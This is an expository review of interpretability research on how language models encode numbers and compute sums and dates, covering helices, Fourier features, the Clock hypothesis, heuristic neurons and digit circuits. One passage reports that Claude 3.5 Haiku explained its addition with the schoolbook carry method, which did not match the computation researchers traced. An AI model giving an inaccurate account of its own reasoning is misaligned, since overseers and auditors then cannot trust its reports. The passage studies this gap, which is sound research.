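Zhu, Dai and Sui argued in 2025 that language models encode the value of a number linearly. They trained probes to estimate the logarithm of a number from a model's activations, according to *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025). The estimates correlated with the true values but were seldom exact, which could mean that models store numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík and colleagues argue instead that the probes were designed to detect the wrong structure.

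They studied models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, all of which have a token for every number from 0 to 999. A model has only one embedding for each number, so a useful probe must identify numbers that weren't in its training data. Their sine-based probe reduces an embedding to 100 values and compares these with a pattern for each of the 1,000 numbers. Each pattern is a mixture of sine and cosine waves evaluated at that number. The probe learns the mixture from some of the numbers, then uses it to calculate patterns for the rest.

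This probe decoded held-out numbers almost perfectly in nearly every model. It was consistently more accurate than probes based on the number's value, its logarithm or its binary digits. Its accuracy was zero with random or shuffled embeddings, so the pattern wasn't an artifact of the probe.

The two sets of results are compatible. A helix contains a line as well as circles, and a probe that reads only the line should give estimates that follow the number's size but miss its exact value. The word "linear" can also mislead, because the sine-based probe applies a linear map to the embedding too, but is used to detect waves, whereas the earlier probes were used to detect the value.

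OLMo 2 32B is an exception, since its embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the sine-based probe did poorly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, on pairs of numbers below 500, and 0.37% of subtractions below 1,000. Llama 3 8B, whose embeddings do have the pattern, got 0.24% of the additions and 0.01% of the subtractions wrong. A model can evidently be very accurate without wave-like embeddings. OLMo 2 32B might still build circles in later layers, which a study of embeddings can't rule out. Anyone checking a model's arithmetic through its circles would first have to confirm that the model has them.

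### Similarity across models and layers

If most models share an encoding, a tool built for one might work on others with little change. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, compared number encodings across eight models from the same three families. It measured the similarities between numbers within each model, such as whether 17 is represented more like 27 than like 40. For every pair of models, these similarities matched more closely for numbers than for a random sample of 1,000 other tokens, although the Phi models matched the rest less well.

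The eight models also had the same 63 strongest waves, out of about 500 possible. Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement. Shared waves are weaker evidence than shared similarities, because how often numbers appear in text can produce similar peaks on its own.

Within a model, the encoding changes little from layer to layer. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a sine-based probe trained on one layer could generally decode numbers from the others, except the first and last. In six models, probes trained on all layers but one intermediate layer decoded numbers from that layer with close to 100% accuracy. The researchers attribute this mainly to the residual stream, which can carry a number's encoding through many layers largely intact.

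Most experiments on number encodings use bare numbers or sums written as formulas. Štefánik and colleagues instead collected about 700,000 passages on time, arithmetic, medicine and cooking. Their sine-based probes decoded the numbers in these passages from the models' activations with more than 90% accuracy in most cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on formulas, but probes trained on formulas didn't work well on ordinary text. A monitor for invoices or prescriptions would therefore need training on similar documents.

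Long numbers span several tokens and are harder to decode. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe at a number's last token could recover the token before it 99% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens (about a billion and up) and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

These results come from English-centred models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The size limit means the evidence for a universal encoding does not include OLMo 2 32B, the known exception.

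### Is a helix the right shape?

A helix can fit well without being the best description. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared several shapes in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B during two-digit addition and multiplication. They read the activations at the equals sign, where the model assembles its answer, so their results don't directly describe the helices at the input tokens.

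Their candidates included a line, a circle, a helix with one period, a *ribbon* (a helix whose radius changes steadily with the number) and a *torus* (a combination of two circles with different periods). The baseline was a non-repeating cubic curve. The researchers scored each shape on how well it predicted the activations, with a built-in penalty for unnecessary flexibility. They scored the shapes separately for quantities such as the carry or the last digit of the answer, at five layers and with three ways of preparing the data.

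The ribbon scored highest in 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons, the torus in 230, the cubic baseline in 13, the circle in 4 and the one-period helix in 2. A ribbon or a torus won all 338 comparisons that had a clear winner.

This is a smaller challenge to the helix than it looks from the numbers, because an ordinary helix is a ribbon with a constant radius. The result therefore refines the earlier description. The comparison also left out the four-circle version, which did best in the patching tests. Kumar and colleagues suggest that position may matter, because at the equals sign an activation has begun to turn towards the direction for the answer token, a change that a ribbon can fit but a plain circle can't.

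It is harder to tell whether a shape belongs to the quantity under study or to a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit of the answer might be detecting the 21 instead. The researchers listed such related quantities in advance, removed their directions from the activations and fitted the shapes again. They judged that only 19% of 1,330 shapes belonged to the quantity itself and that the rest were inherited from related ones. A shape passed only if it beat the cubic baseline by more after the removal than before. Even a shape that kept most of its lead counted as inherited, so the 81% that failed may overstate how many are by-products.

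They also removed every direction that a probe had found for a quantity, which reduced accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Removing only the directions that the fitted shape occupied (five at most) reduced it by 7.7 points, 61% as much.

The effect was smallest in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing all the probe's directions lowered its score by 5.0 points, compared with 15.4 for GPT-J and 18.1 for Pythia. The shape accounted for 42% of Llama's drop. Llama was also the most accurate of the three at addition in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, at 98.0%, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia. The evidence that these shapes matter is therefore weakest in the most capable of the three models.

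Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met all four of the study's standards: a probe could find the quantity, the evidence clearly supported a shape in the activations, the shape belonged to that quantity, and removing the shape changed the output. Shapes that belonged to their quantity affected the output about as often as inherited shapes did.

### Why do the circles appear?

A straight line would be a simpler way to store numbers than a circle or helix, and a line fits GPT-J's activations well. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to the activations for 0 to 99, it explained 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997). They then added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on this line, and counted a sum as correct if the result was closest to the right answer's position. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

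Even such a good fit isn't precise enough for reliable addition, as a rough calculation shows. The numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so leaving 0.3% of the variance unexplained means a typical error of about 1.6 for one number and 2.2 for the sum of two. If the errors are random, the sum falls within half a unit of the right answer about 18% of the time.

Levy and Geva also suggest that digit circles help a model resist noise. That would make circles useful, but it doesn't explain how training on text produces them.

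Part of the pattern comes directly from the training text. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including word embeddings that predate large language models. They found the same peaks in counts of how often each number appears in the training text. A likely reason is that writers prefer round numbers, using 50 more often than 47.

Fu and colleagues prove that a Fourier peak can appear even when a linear probe can't reliably read the remainders. One of their examples stores each number *n* as a single value, 3.1*n* plus 1.9 times its last digit. The values lie on a line and generally increase with *n*, but a Fourier transform detects a small ripple that repeats every ten numbers. A linear probe for the last digit can only cut this line into ten intervals, one per digit. Any long stretch of the line contains numbers with every last digit,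 so the probe does barely better than guessing.

The spacing between numbers can change without affecting the peak at period 10. In this example, 17 and 27 are 31 units apart. If that gap shrinks to 0.03 while the gap between 17 and 18 stays at 5, numbers with the same last digit bunch together and a linear probe can identify each group, yet the peak is exactly as strong as before. A peak is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read the remainder. This explains why the LSTM failed the probe test despite having a stronger period-10 pattern than the transformer. Its numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the groups overlapped.

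Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on altered versions of the same text to find out what makes the remainders readable. They scored a linear probe for the last digit from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

| Training condition | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight number tokens visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
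| Only one number token visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers taken from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number drawn at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | About 0 |

The peaks were nearly identical in all these models. The readable remainders came partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. When the researchers trained the original model and the random-number model further on long addition, the original learned faster. This fits the idea that readable remainders help with arithmetic, but the random-number model had also lost everything else that text can teach about numbers.

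The score also depends on the network's design and on the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training. When Fu and colleagues gave the LSTM residual connections like a transformer's, its score for the last digit rose from chance to 39. The transformer scored 85.4 with the Muon optimizer and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2, a different type of network, did slightly better with AdamW.

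Training on addition alone can also produce remainders that probes can read, depending on the tokenizer. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Probes recovered the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Each output token in this task is a sum modulo 1,000, allowing for a carry, and 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. When every number and answer fitted into one token, the task no longer required remainders. The probes stayed near chance, and the encoding varied with the optimizer and the random initialization.

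The number base determined which remainders appeared. In networks that learned addition in base 15, probes could read the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. They note that 10 and 15 split into smaller factors that share no divisor above 1, which lets the network divide the task into smaller independent ones, but 16 can't be split this way.

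Larger language models may encode numbers with more periods than the four in the helix fitted to GPT-J. Fu and colleagues probed the number embeddings of eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. All eight scored at least 98 for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and Llama 3 8B also scored 99.8 modulo 3. Seven of the eight were near chance modulo 7, but DeepSeek-V3, which is about a hundred times the size of GPT-J, scored 84. Being able to read a remainder from a model's embeddings doesn't prove that the model has a circle with that period or uses it.

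### Building the encoding in

Pretrained models learn periodic features, so designers could supply them from the start. FoNE, a 2025 method by some of the researchers who studied GPT-2-XL, gives each number a single token with Fourier features built into its embedding. Fu and colleagues cite FoNE as evidence that such embeddings improve arithmetic learning.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, tested encodings modelled on this idea. Their encoder calculates a sine and cosine of the number with a period of each power of ten from 0.001 to 10¹², and adds separate signals for size and sign. On the circles of period 10, 100 and 1,000, 372 is at 72°, 259.2° and 133.9°. A formula gives these positions, even for numbers the model has never seen, so the model doesn't have to learn them.

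The researchers trained several small models on addition with and without such an encoding and tested them on longer numbers. Each cell below shows the accuracy with ordinary text, followed by the accuracy with the built-in encoding.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% → 99.5% | 0% → 58.3% | 0% → 1.4% |
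| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 73.4% | 0% → 10.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% → 97.7% | 0.1% → 26.7% | 0% → 0.1% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% → 99.1% | 13.6% → 33.6% | 2.3% → 8.2% |

The gains are large within the training length for the weaker models and just beyond it for all four, but accuracy collapses when the numbers get a few digits longer. The gains also can't be attributed to the Fourier features alone, because GPT-2 also received the digits of both numbers in aligned columns, and the other three models had extra training targets, such as the length of the answer and the pattern of carries.

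With the extra features and training, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal encoding 84.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training, but the model still failed on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues had more success at that length by labeling each digit's column. On numbers three or four digits longer than any in training, Qwen3-0.6B reached 34.2% with these labels, compared with 10.4% with the Fourier-style encoding.

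## How does a language model compute a sum in one pass?

Helices at the input tokens give a model two encoded numbers, but not their sum. To complete "17 + 25 =", GPT-J has to bring both numbers to the equals sign, combine them and score the token 42 above every other, all within 28 layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this process for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They concluded that GPT-J uses a form of the Clock algorithm, in four steps:

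1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own tokens.
2. A small number of attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token, the equals sign.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18, with help from a few heads, turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27, with a few more heads, turn that helix into logits for the answer.

The evidence for step 1 comes from patching at the input tokens. To test the other steps, the researchers repeated the patching at the last token, with a helix fitted for *a* + *b*. At some layers, this nine-entry helix worked better than the 27 leading principal components of the activations.

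### Which parts of GPT-J do the work?

A component can raise the correct answer's logit directly or by changing the input to later components. Activation patching measures both effects together, and a variant called *path patching* isolates the direct effect. If a component has a large total effect but a small direct effect, it influences the answer mainly through later layers.

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, 16 in each layer. Patching just 20 of them produced 84% of the effect of patching them all. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted these 20 into three groups:

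| Heads | Layers | Tokens they draw on | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9–14, and one each in 16 and 18 | *a* and *b* | The helices for *a* and *b*, mostly to later MLPs |
| 4 | 15–18 | *a*, *b* and the last token | The helices for *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, to later MLPs |
| 5 | 24–26, and one in 19 | The last token | The helix for *a* + *b*, directly to the logits |

When the researchers limited each head to the role in its row, the 20 heads kept almost 80% of their combined effect. Only the four heads in the middle row could be helping create the sum. The others move numbers, so most of the adding has to happen in the MLPs.

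Eleven of the 28 MLPs, those in layers 14–27 except 15, 24 and 25, accounted for 95% of the effect of patching all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for *a* + *b* fits their output increasingly well, and most of their effect is indirect. From layer 19, the fit gets worse and more of the effect goes directly to the logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret this change as the model switching from building the sum to converting it into an answer.

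They also examined individual neurons. Each MLP has 16,384, and patching every one would have taken too much computation, so they estimated each neuron's effect from gradients and kept the 4,587 most influential, about 1% of the total. With all the other neurons fixed at their average values, GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly.

They then described the input to each of these neurons with a formula:

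*N*(*a*, *b*) = Σₜ *c*ₜ*t* + Σₜ Σ_T *c*ₜ,_T cos(2π(*t* − *d*ₜ,_T)/*T*)

Here *t* stands for *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* in turn, and *T* for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each *c* sets the strength of a line or wave, and each *d* sets where a wave peaks. For example, if the strongest term has *t* = *a* + *b*, *T* = 10 and *d* = 4, the neuron's input is highest when the sum ends in 4. The formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, far fewer than the 10,000 pairs of inputs it has to describe.

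Replacing the real inputs of the 4,587 neurons with these formulas preserved about 75% of the reduced model's performance. The reduced model was right on 80% of prompts, so with the formulas it was right on about 60%. The fits also show the change at layer 19. Neurons in earlier layers depend mainly on the waves in *a* and *b*, and those in later layers depend mainly on the waves in *a* + *b*.

Many of the neurons that respond to the sum raise and lower the logits of possible answers with a period of 200, which is missing from both the helix and the formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this period may separate sums below 100 from those above.

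### The step that no one has isolated

Unlike other methods, the Clock combines two angles by multiplying their sines and cosines. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the MLPs in layers 14–18 take in helices for *a* and *b* and produce one for *a* + *b*. They suspect that the MLPs do this with the Clock's trigonometric identity, but could not find the calculation in the model.

The small networks are only a limited guide to how GPT-J adds. In the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, attention supplied much of the multiplication. GPT-J's attention heads mostly copy, which makes it more like the fixed-attention network in which Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm. A Pizza network also ends up with the position of *a* + *b* on each circle, so finding that position at GPT-J's last token doesn't show which method produced it. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves cite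 the Pizza algorithm as a reason to think the Clock may be one of several methods working together. They have strong evidence for the crucial step's inputs and outputs, but the Clock is a hypothesis about how the step turns one into the other.

### Size and remainder in GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues found a different division of work in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model that they had trained further on addition. They converted the activations at each layer into logits to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. They also converted the output of each MLP and attention layer into logits. When the model was asked to "put together 15 and 93", most MLPs raised the logits of numbers near 108. Some also raised the logits of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number.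 The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the logits of even numbers. Nearly all the attention layers raised the logits of numbers according to their remainder.

To test whether the model needs both patterns, the researchers removed either the short waves (periods of about 10 or less) or the long waves from the attention and MLP outputs. Without filtering, accuracy was 99.7%.

| Filtered part | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
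|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

As expected, removing long waves from the MLPs left the model off by 10, 50 or 100 but with the last digit still right, and removing short waves from attention left it off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and that attention mainly computes remainders.

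Removing the short waves from attention lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points, and removing them from the MLPs lowers it by less than 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73 (last row). The MLPs must therefore also supply remainders, and can partly compensate when the short waves are removed from attention.

Filtering also can't show whether a component computes a remainder or only passes it on. In GPT-J, five late heads carry the finished helix from the MLPs to the output, and removing the short waves from heads like these would make the last digit wrong even if the heads did no arithmetic. This could reconcile the two accounts, although GPT-2-XL is smaller and was specially trained on addition, so it may work differently.

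### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar split between size and last digit in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable approximation made of *features*, units that tend to respond to something recognisable. The researchers then trace which features influence which others on a particular prompt.

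"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths for computing 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the exact last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds into one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which feeds into one for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

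The feature for adding 6 and 9 acts like one entry in a memorised addition table, and it is also active in text that contains no written sum. One example is a table of astronomical observations that each last 38 or 39 minutes. When an observation starts at minute 6, the feature is active and the model predicts that it will end at minute 45. Another example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995, the year that volume appeared. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The same last-digit mechanism therefore contributes to numbers that a reader might assume the model had remembered.

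The researchers also asked Claude how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but it doesn't match the two paths they had traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and separately learned its own way of adding. The tracing relies on an approximation and could have missed a step. Even so, an auditor can't treat a model's explanation of a sum as a record of how it calculated the answer.

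### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, each too crude to give the answer alone, rather than by using a coherent algorithm. They call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics". They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, testing the four basic operations on numbers from 0 to 300, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

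The findings on attention in Llama 3 8B resemble those for GPT-J. Six heads were enough for addition, including one that copies the first number to the last token, one that copies the second and one that copies the operator. A probe could recover the answer at the last token only from layer 16 onwards. In each of the later layers, the 200 most important neurons for an operation, about 1.5% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

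The researchers then compared each neuron's responses with a list of simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of those numbers. Others respond when an input leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, or when the answer has a 6 in the tens place. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the highest. A neuron counted as following a rule if the prompts that fit the rule overlapped by at least 60% with those that activated the neuron most. Of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation, 91% followed at least one rule.

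Two experiments showed that these neurons matter. In the first, switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and hurt performance more on prompts covered by the rule than on others. In the second, switching off neurons whose rules applied to a given prompt hurt performance much more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons that followed other rules.

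They also checked whether the rules had replaced an earlier algorithm. They tested saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, starting with the earliest one that was good at arithmetic. In every copy, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so the rules seem to have been the main mechanism throughout.

Much of this evidence is compatible with a Clock, because a neuron that responds to one part of a circle seems to follow a narrow rule when studied on its own. For example, if a neuron receives cos(2π(*a* + *b* − 2)/5), its input is 1 when the sum leaves remainder 2 modulo 5, 0.31 for the remainders on either side and −0.81 for the other two. If the neuron is active only when this input is high, it follows the rule "remainder 2 modulo 5". Similarly, a neuron that receives a wave of period 100 peaking at 50 can follow a range rule,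 because its input stays above 0.8 for sums from 40 to 60.

The two accounts differ on how the neurons work together. If GPT-J uses a Clock, its earlier neurons should create a shared representation of the sum for later ones to use. The patching results support this, and we wouldn't expect it from a collection of unrelated rules. The heuristics account allows for neurons that don't fit the helix. The fitted helix has only the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, but Nikankin and colleagues' rules include remainders modulo 3, 7 and 13, and one subtraction neuron in Llama 3 8B favours multiples of 8. Neurons like these could account for some of the quarter of performance that GPT-J lost with the fitted formulas.

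When GPT-J adds two numbers below 100, its periodic neurons probably each follow a narrow rule and together build and use a helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are part of the mechanism, but not all of it. The case for a shared helix is weaker in Llama, the model family they studied most closely.

### Separate neurons for each digit

The narrow rules may also belong to a structure that handles the digits of a number partly separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found partly separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. Their main tests used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which use a single token for each three-digit number, so the separation does not come from the input being split into digits.

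The researchers used sums without carries, such as 347 + 231. For each digit place, they looked for a group of neurons whose activations distinguished one digit sum from another, such as 7 + 1 from 4 + 3. They then replaced one group's activations with those from another sum. Copying the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer, with only the chosen digit changed, in tests where the two sums differed in their second number.

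| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

When the intervention had an effect, it usually changed the intended digit and left the others unchanged, but it often failed, especially in the largest model. The groups together also contained about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%. The two methods select neurons by different criteria, since a neuron can vary with a digit without being necessary for the answer.

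Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristics are parts of these digit circuits. In a small sample from Llama 3 8B, a neuron that responds to even answers belonged to the units group, and one that responds to answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group.

A purely digit-by-digit method would fail on any sum with a carry, so the researchers also tested sums that have one. They copied the activations of the units neurons from sums like 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into sums like 347 + 231 = 578. If those neurons also conveyed the carry, the answer should become 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, which suggests that the model handles carries elsewhere. This doesn't rule out a Clock, because on a period-100 circle 47 + 25 lands directly on 72 with no separate carry, and changing only the units neurons could leave that circle unchanged.

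Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into single digits, so the first token it produces after "347 + 231 =" is 5, the hundreds digit of the sum. Baeumel and colleagues found that one group of neurons, for the hundreds digit, contained 70–90% of the MLP neurons in each of the later layers. A second group, for the tens digit, was large only in layers 28–31, and they found no group for the units digit. They suggest that the tens group may determine whether a carry will change the hundreds digit. The lack of a units group matches the finding in *The Lookahead Limitation* that probes mostly failed to find the units digit at this point. A model that generates one digit at a time needs a circuit for the next digit and some way to anticipate a carry, but not full circuits for all three digits at once.

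### Why is the evidence weaker for Llama?

In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix works well at the input tokens, but patching in the helix for *a* + *b* at the last token restored the answer less effectively than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's MLP design is the reason. In the simple MLPs of GPT-J and Pythia, each neuron takes one weighted sum of the activation and applies a fixed function to it. In Llama's *gated* MLPs, each neuron takes two weighted sums, applies a function to one and multiplies the result by the other.

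The researchers think gating could allow other algorithms to develop, but they didn't investigate this. Gating involves multiplication, which the Clock needs, so it isn't an obvious obstacle to a Clock. In a post accompanying the paper, Subhash Kantamneni writes that language models probably combine several algorithms, with Llama relying more on ones that GPT-J and Pythia don't use.

The fitted helix may also lack some of the circles that Llama uses. Feucht and colleagues found an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), this mechanism serves several kinds of task and has circles of period 20 and 50 as well as 2, 5, 10 and 100. If the model's answer depends on the circles of period 20 and 50, a helix without them would restore only part of it.

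### Which models and which numbers?

The evidence covers different models and ranges of numbers:

| Model | Numbers added | What the experiments support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0–99 | A helix for the sum, with the layers that build and use it identified |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0–99 | A helix for the sum, without a detailed account of the parts |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–99 | Helices for the inputs, with weaker evidence of one for the sum |
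| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0–99 | Separate paths for rough size and last digit, traced in detail for 36 + 59 |
| GPT-2-XL, trained further on addition | 0–260 | Long waves for size and short waves for remainders, both necessary |
| GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | 0–300 | A small share of neurons, most of which follow narrow rules |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B | 100–999, mostly without carries | Partly separate groups of neurons for each digit |
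| Gemma 2 9B | 100–999, without carries | One main group for the next digit and a smaller one for the digit after it |

The most complete account, for GPT-J, covers only numbers up to 99, and GPT-J is much less reliable beyond that range. It answered 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums correctly but only 23% of Nikankin and colleagues', which used numbers up to 300. The difference in prompts may also have contributed. Kantamneni and Tegmark added an instruction to output only a number, and found that this kind of prompt worked much better than the bare sum that Nikankin and colleagues used. GPT-J is also one of the worst at adding among the models studied, while Llama 3 8B was right on 97% of sums in the larger range.

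## Are dates and times calculated on circles of their own?

Questions about dates and times involve modular arithmetic, because months repeat every 12, weekdays every 7 and hours every 24. Six months after August, for example, is month 14, which is 2 modulo 12, or February. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which researchers have traced date questions most closely, seems to add ordinary numbers first and then convert the sum into a month. Several language models do have a circle for the months, and a model could use one to answer the question by starting at August and turning halfway round, much as the Clock algorithm does in small networks.

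### Circles for weekdays and months

Researchers often assume that a language model stores each concept along a single direction in its activations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts that need more than one direction. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from only a few of them.

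The autoencoder does better to represent a circle with many dictionary directions spread around it, so that one lies close to any given point. Two directions could describe every point in the circle's plane, but most points would need both at once, and training penalises the autoencoder for every direction it uses. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped similar directions into clusters and rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, three clusters showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

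Two unrelated features plotted against each other can also produce a striking picture, so the researchers needed a test for whether a circle is a single unit. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts *a* and *b* that meet either of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
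- The parts are never active together, as with separate features for different breeds of dog.

A circle meets neither condition. Knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to one or two values, however the axes are rotated. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues scored how closely each cluster met the two conditions. For independence, they measured how much information one coordinate gives about the other and took the lowest value over all rotations. For the second condition, they looked for the direction along which the largest share of points falls close to zero. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the combined score.

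To test whether models use such circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "Four months from January is" and "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 got only 10 and 8 right, about as many as by guessing, even though it has clear circles for both months and weekdays.

In Llama and Mistral, Engels and colleagues then changed the activation at the token for the starting day or month. They moved its position on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. If Monday is moved to Friday's position, "Two days from Monday" should give Sunday. In the early layers, this shifted the answers' scores almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. When they tried positions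 inside and outside Mistral's weekday circle, the answer depended mainly on the position's angle around the circle.

The two models therefore read the starting day or month from the circle. The experiment doesn't show how they add the two days or four months, because the addition happens after they have copied the starting point to the last token.

### Adding numbers first

Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation further in Llama 3.1 8B, comparing questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock with plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

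The researchers first had to find where the model holds the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. They used *distributed alignment search*, which learns a small set of directions in the activation for each quantity. Copying only the part of the activation along those directions from one prompt to another should change that quantity and nothing else. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, which is two months after October. They trained the search on 3,584 pairs of prompts for each task and tested it on 512 others, using only prompts that the model answers correctly.

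For all three kinds of date and time question, the starting point and the amount to add were separately available at the last token just before the MLP in layer 18. Copying either one gave the predicted answer 93–99% of the time. Just after this MLP, copying the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while copying the answer now worked 85% of the time for months and 94–98% for the other tasks. This MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The answer to plain sums appeared at the same place.

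If Llama turned along the month circle, that circle should be visible at the last token during the turn. The researchers looked for it with the kind of probe Engels and colleagues had used. They found the starting month's circle at the month's own token throughout the network, but no reliable circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22–25. This isn't conclusive, because the probe searched only the five leading principal components. Patching between dates and sums is a stronger test.

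Feucht and colleagues took the part of Llama's activation that encodes the answer to "6 + 8 =" and copied it into an unrelated question about months. If Llama handles months as numbers at this point, it should convert 14 into February. At layer 18, these patches produced the predicted month about as often as Llama normally answers such questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time.

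In the other direction, they copied the answer part from a month question into a plain sum. If the question was "six months after August", the model should now write 14 (8 + 6). The model wrote the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never wrote a month. The extra 100 makes sense if date questions leave the hundreds unspecified, since they never involve sums that large. The model also wrote different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, although both lead to March. Both sums would have the same position on a 12-month circle, so the activation at layer 18 must hold the sum before any wrapping.

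### The 28 neurons

The researchers next looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP whose output lies largely in the directions that encode the answer to a plain sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, using a cut-off they chose by eye. Using the same criterion, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

| Task | No change | Only the 28 neurons left on in this MLP | The 28 neurons switched off |
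|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of 1–100 | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| Months, adding 1–12 | 81% | 78% | 37% |
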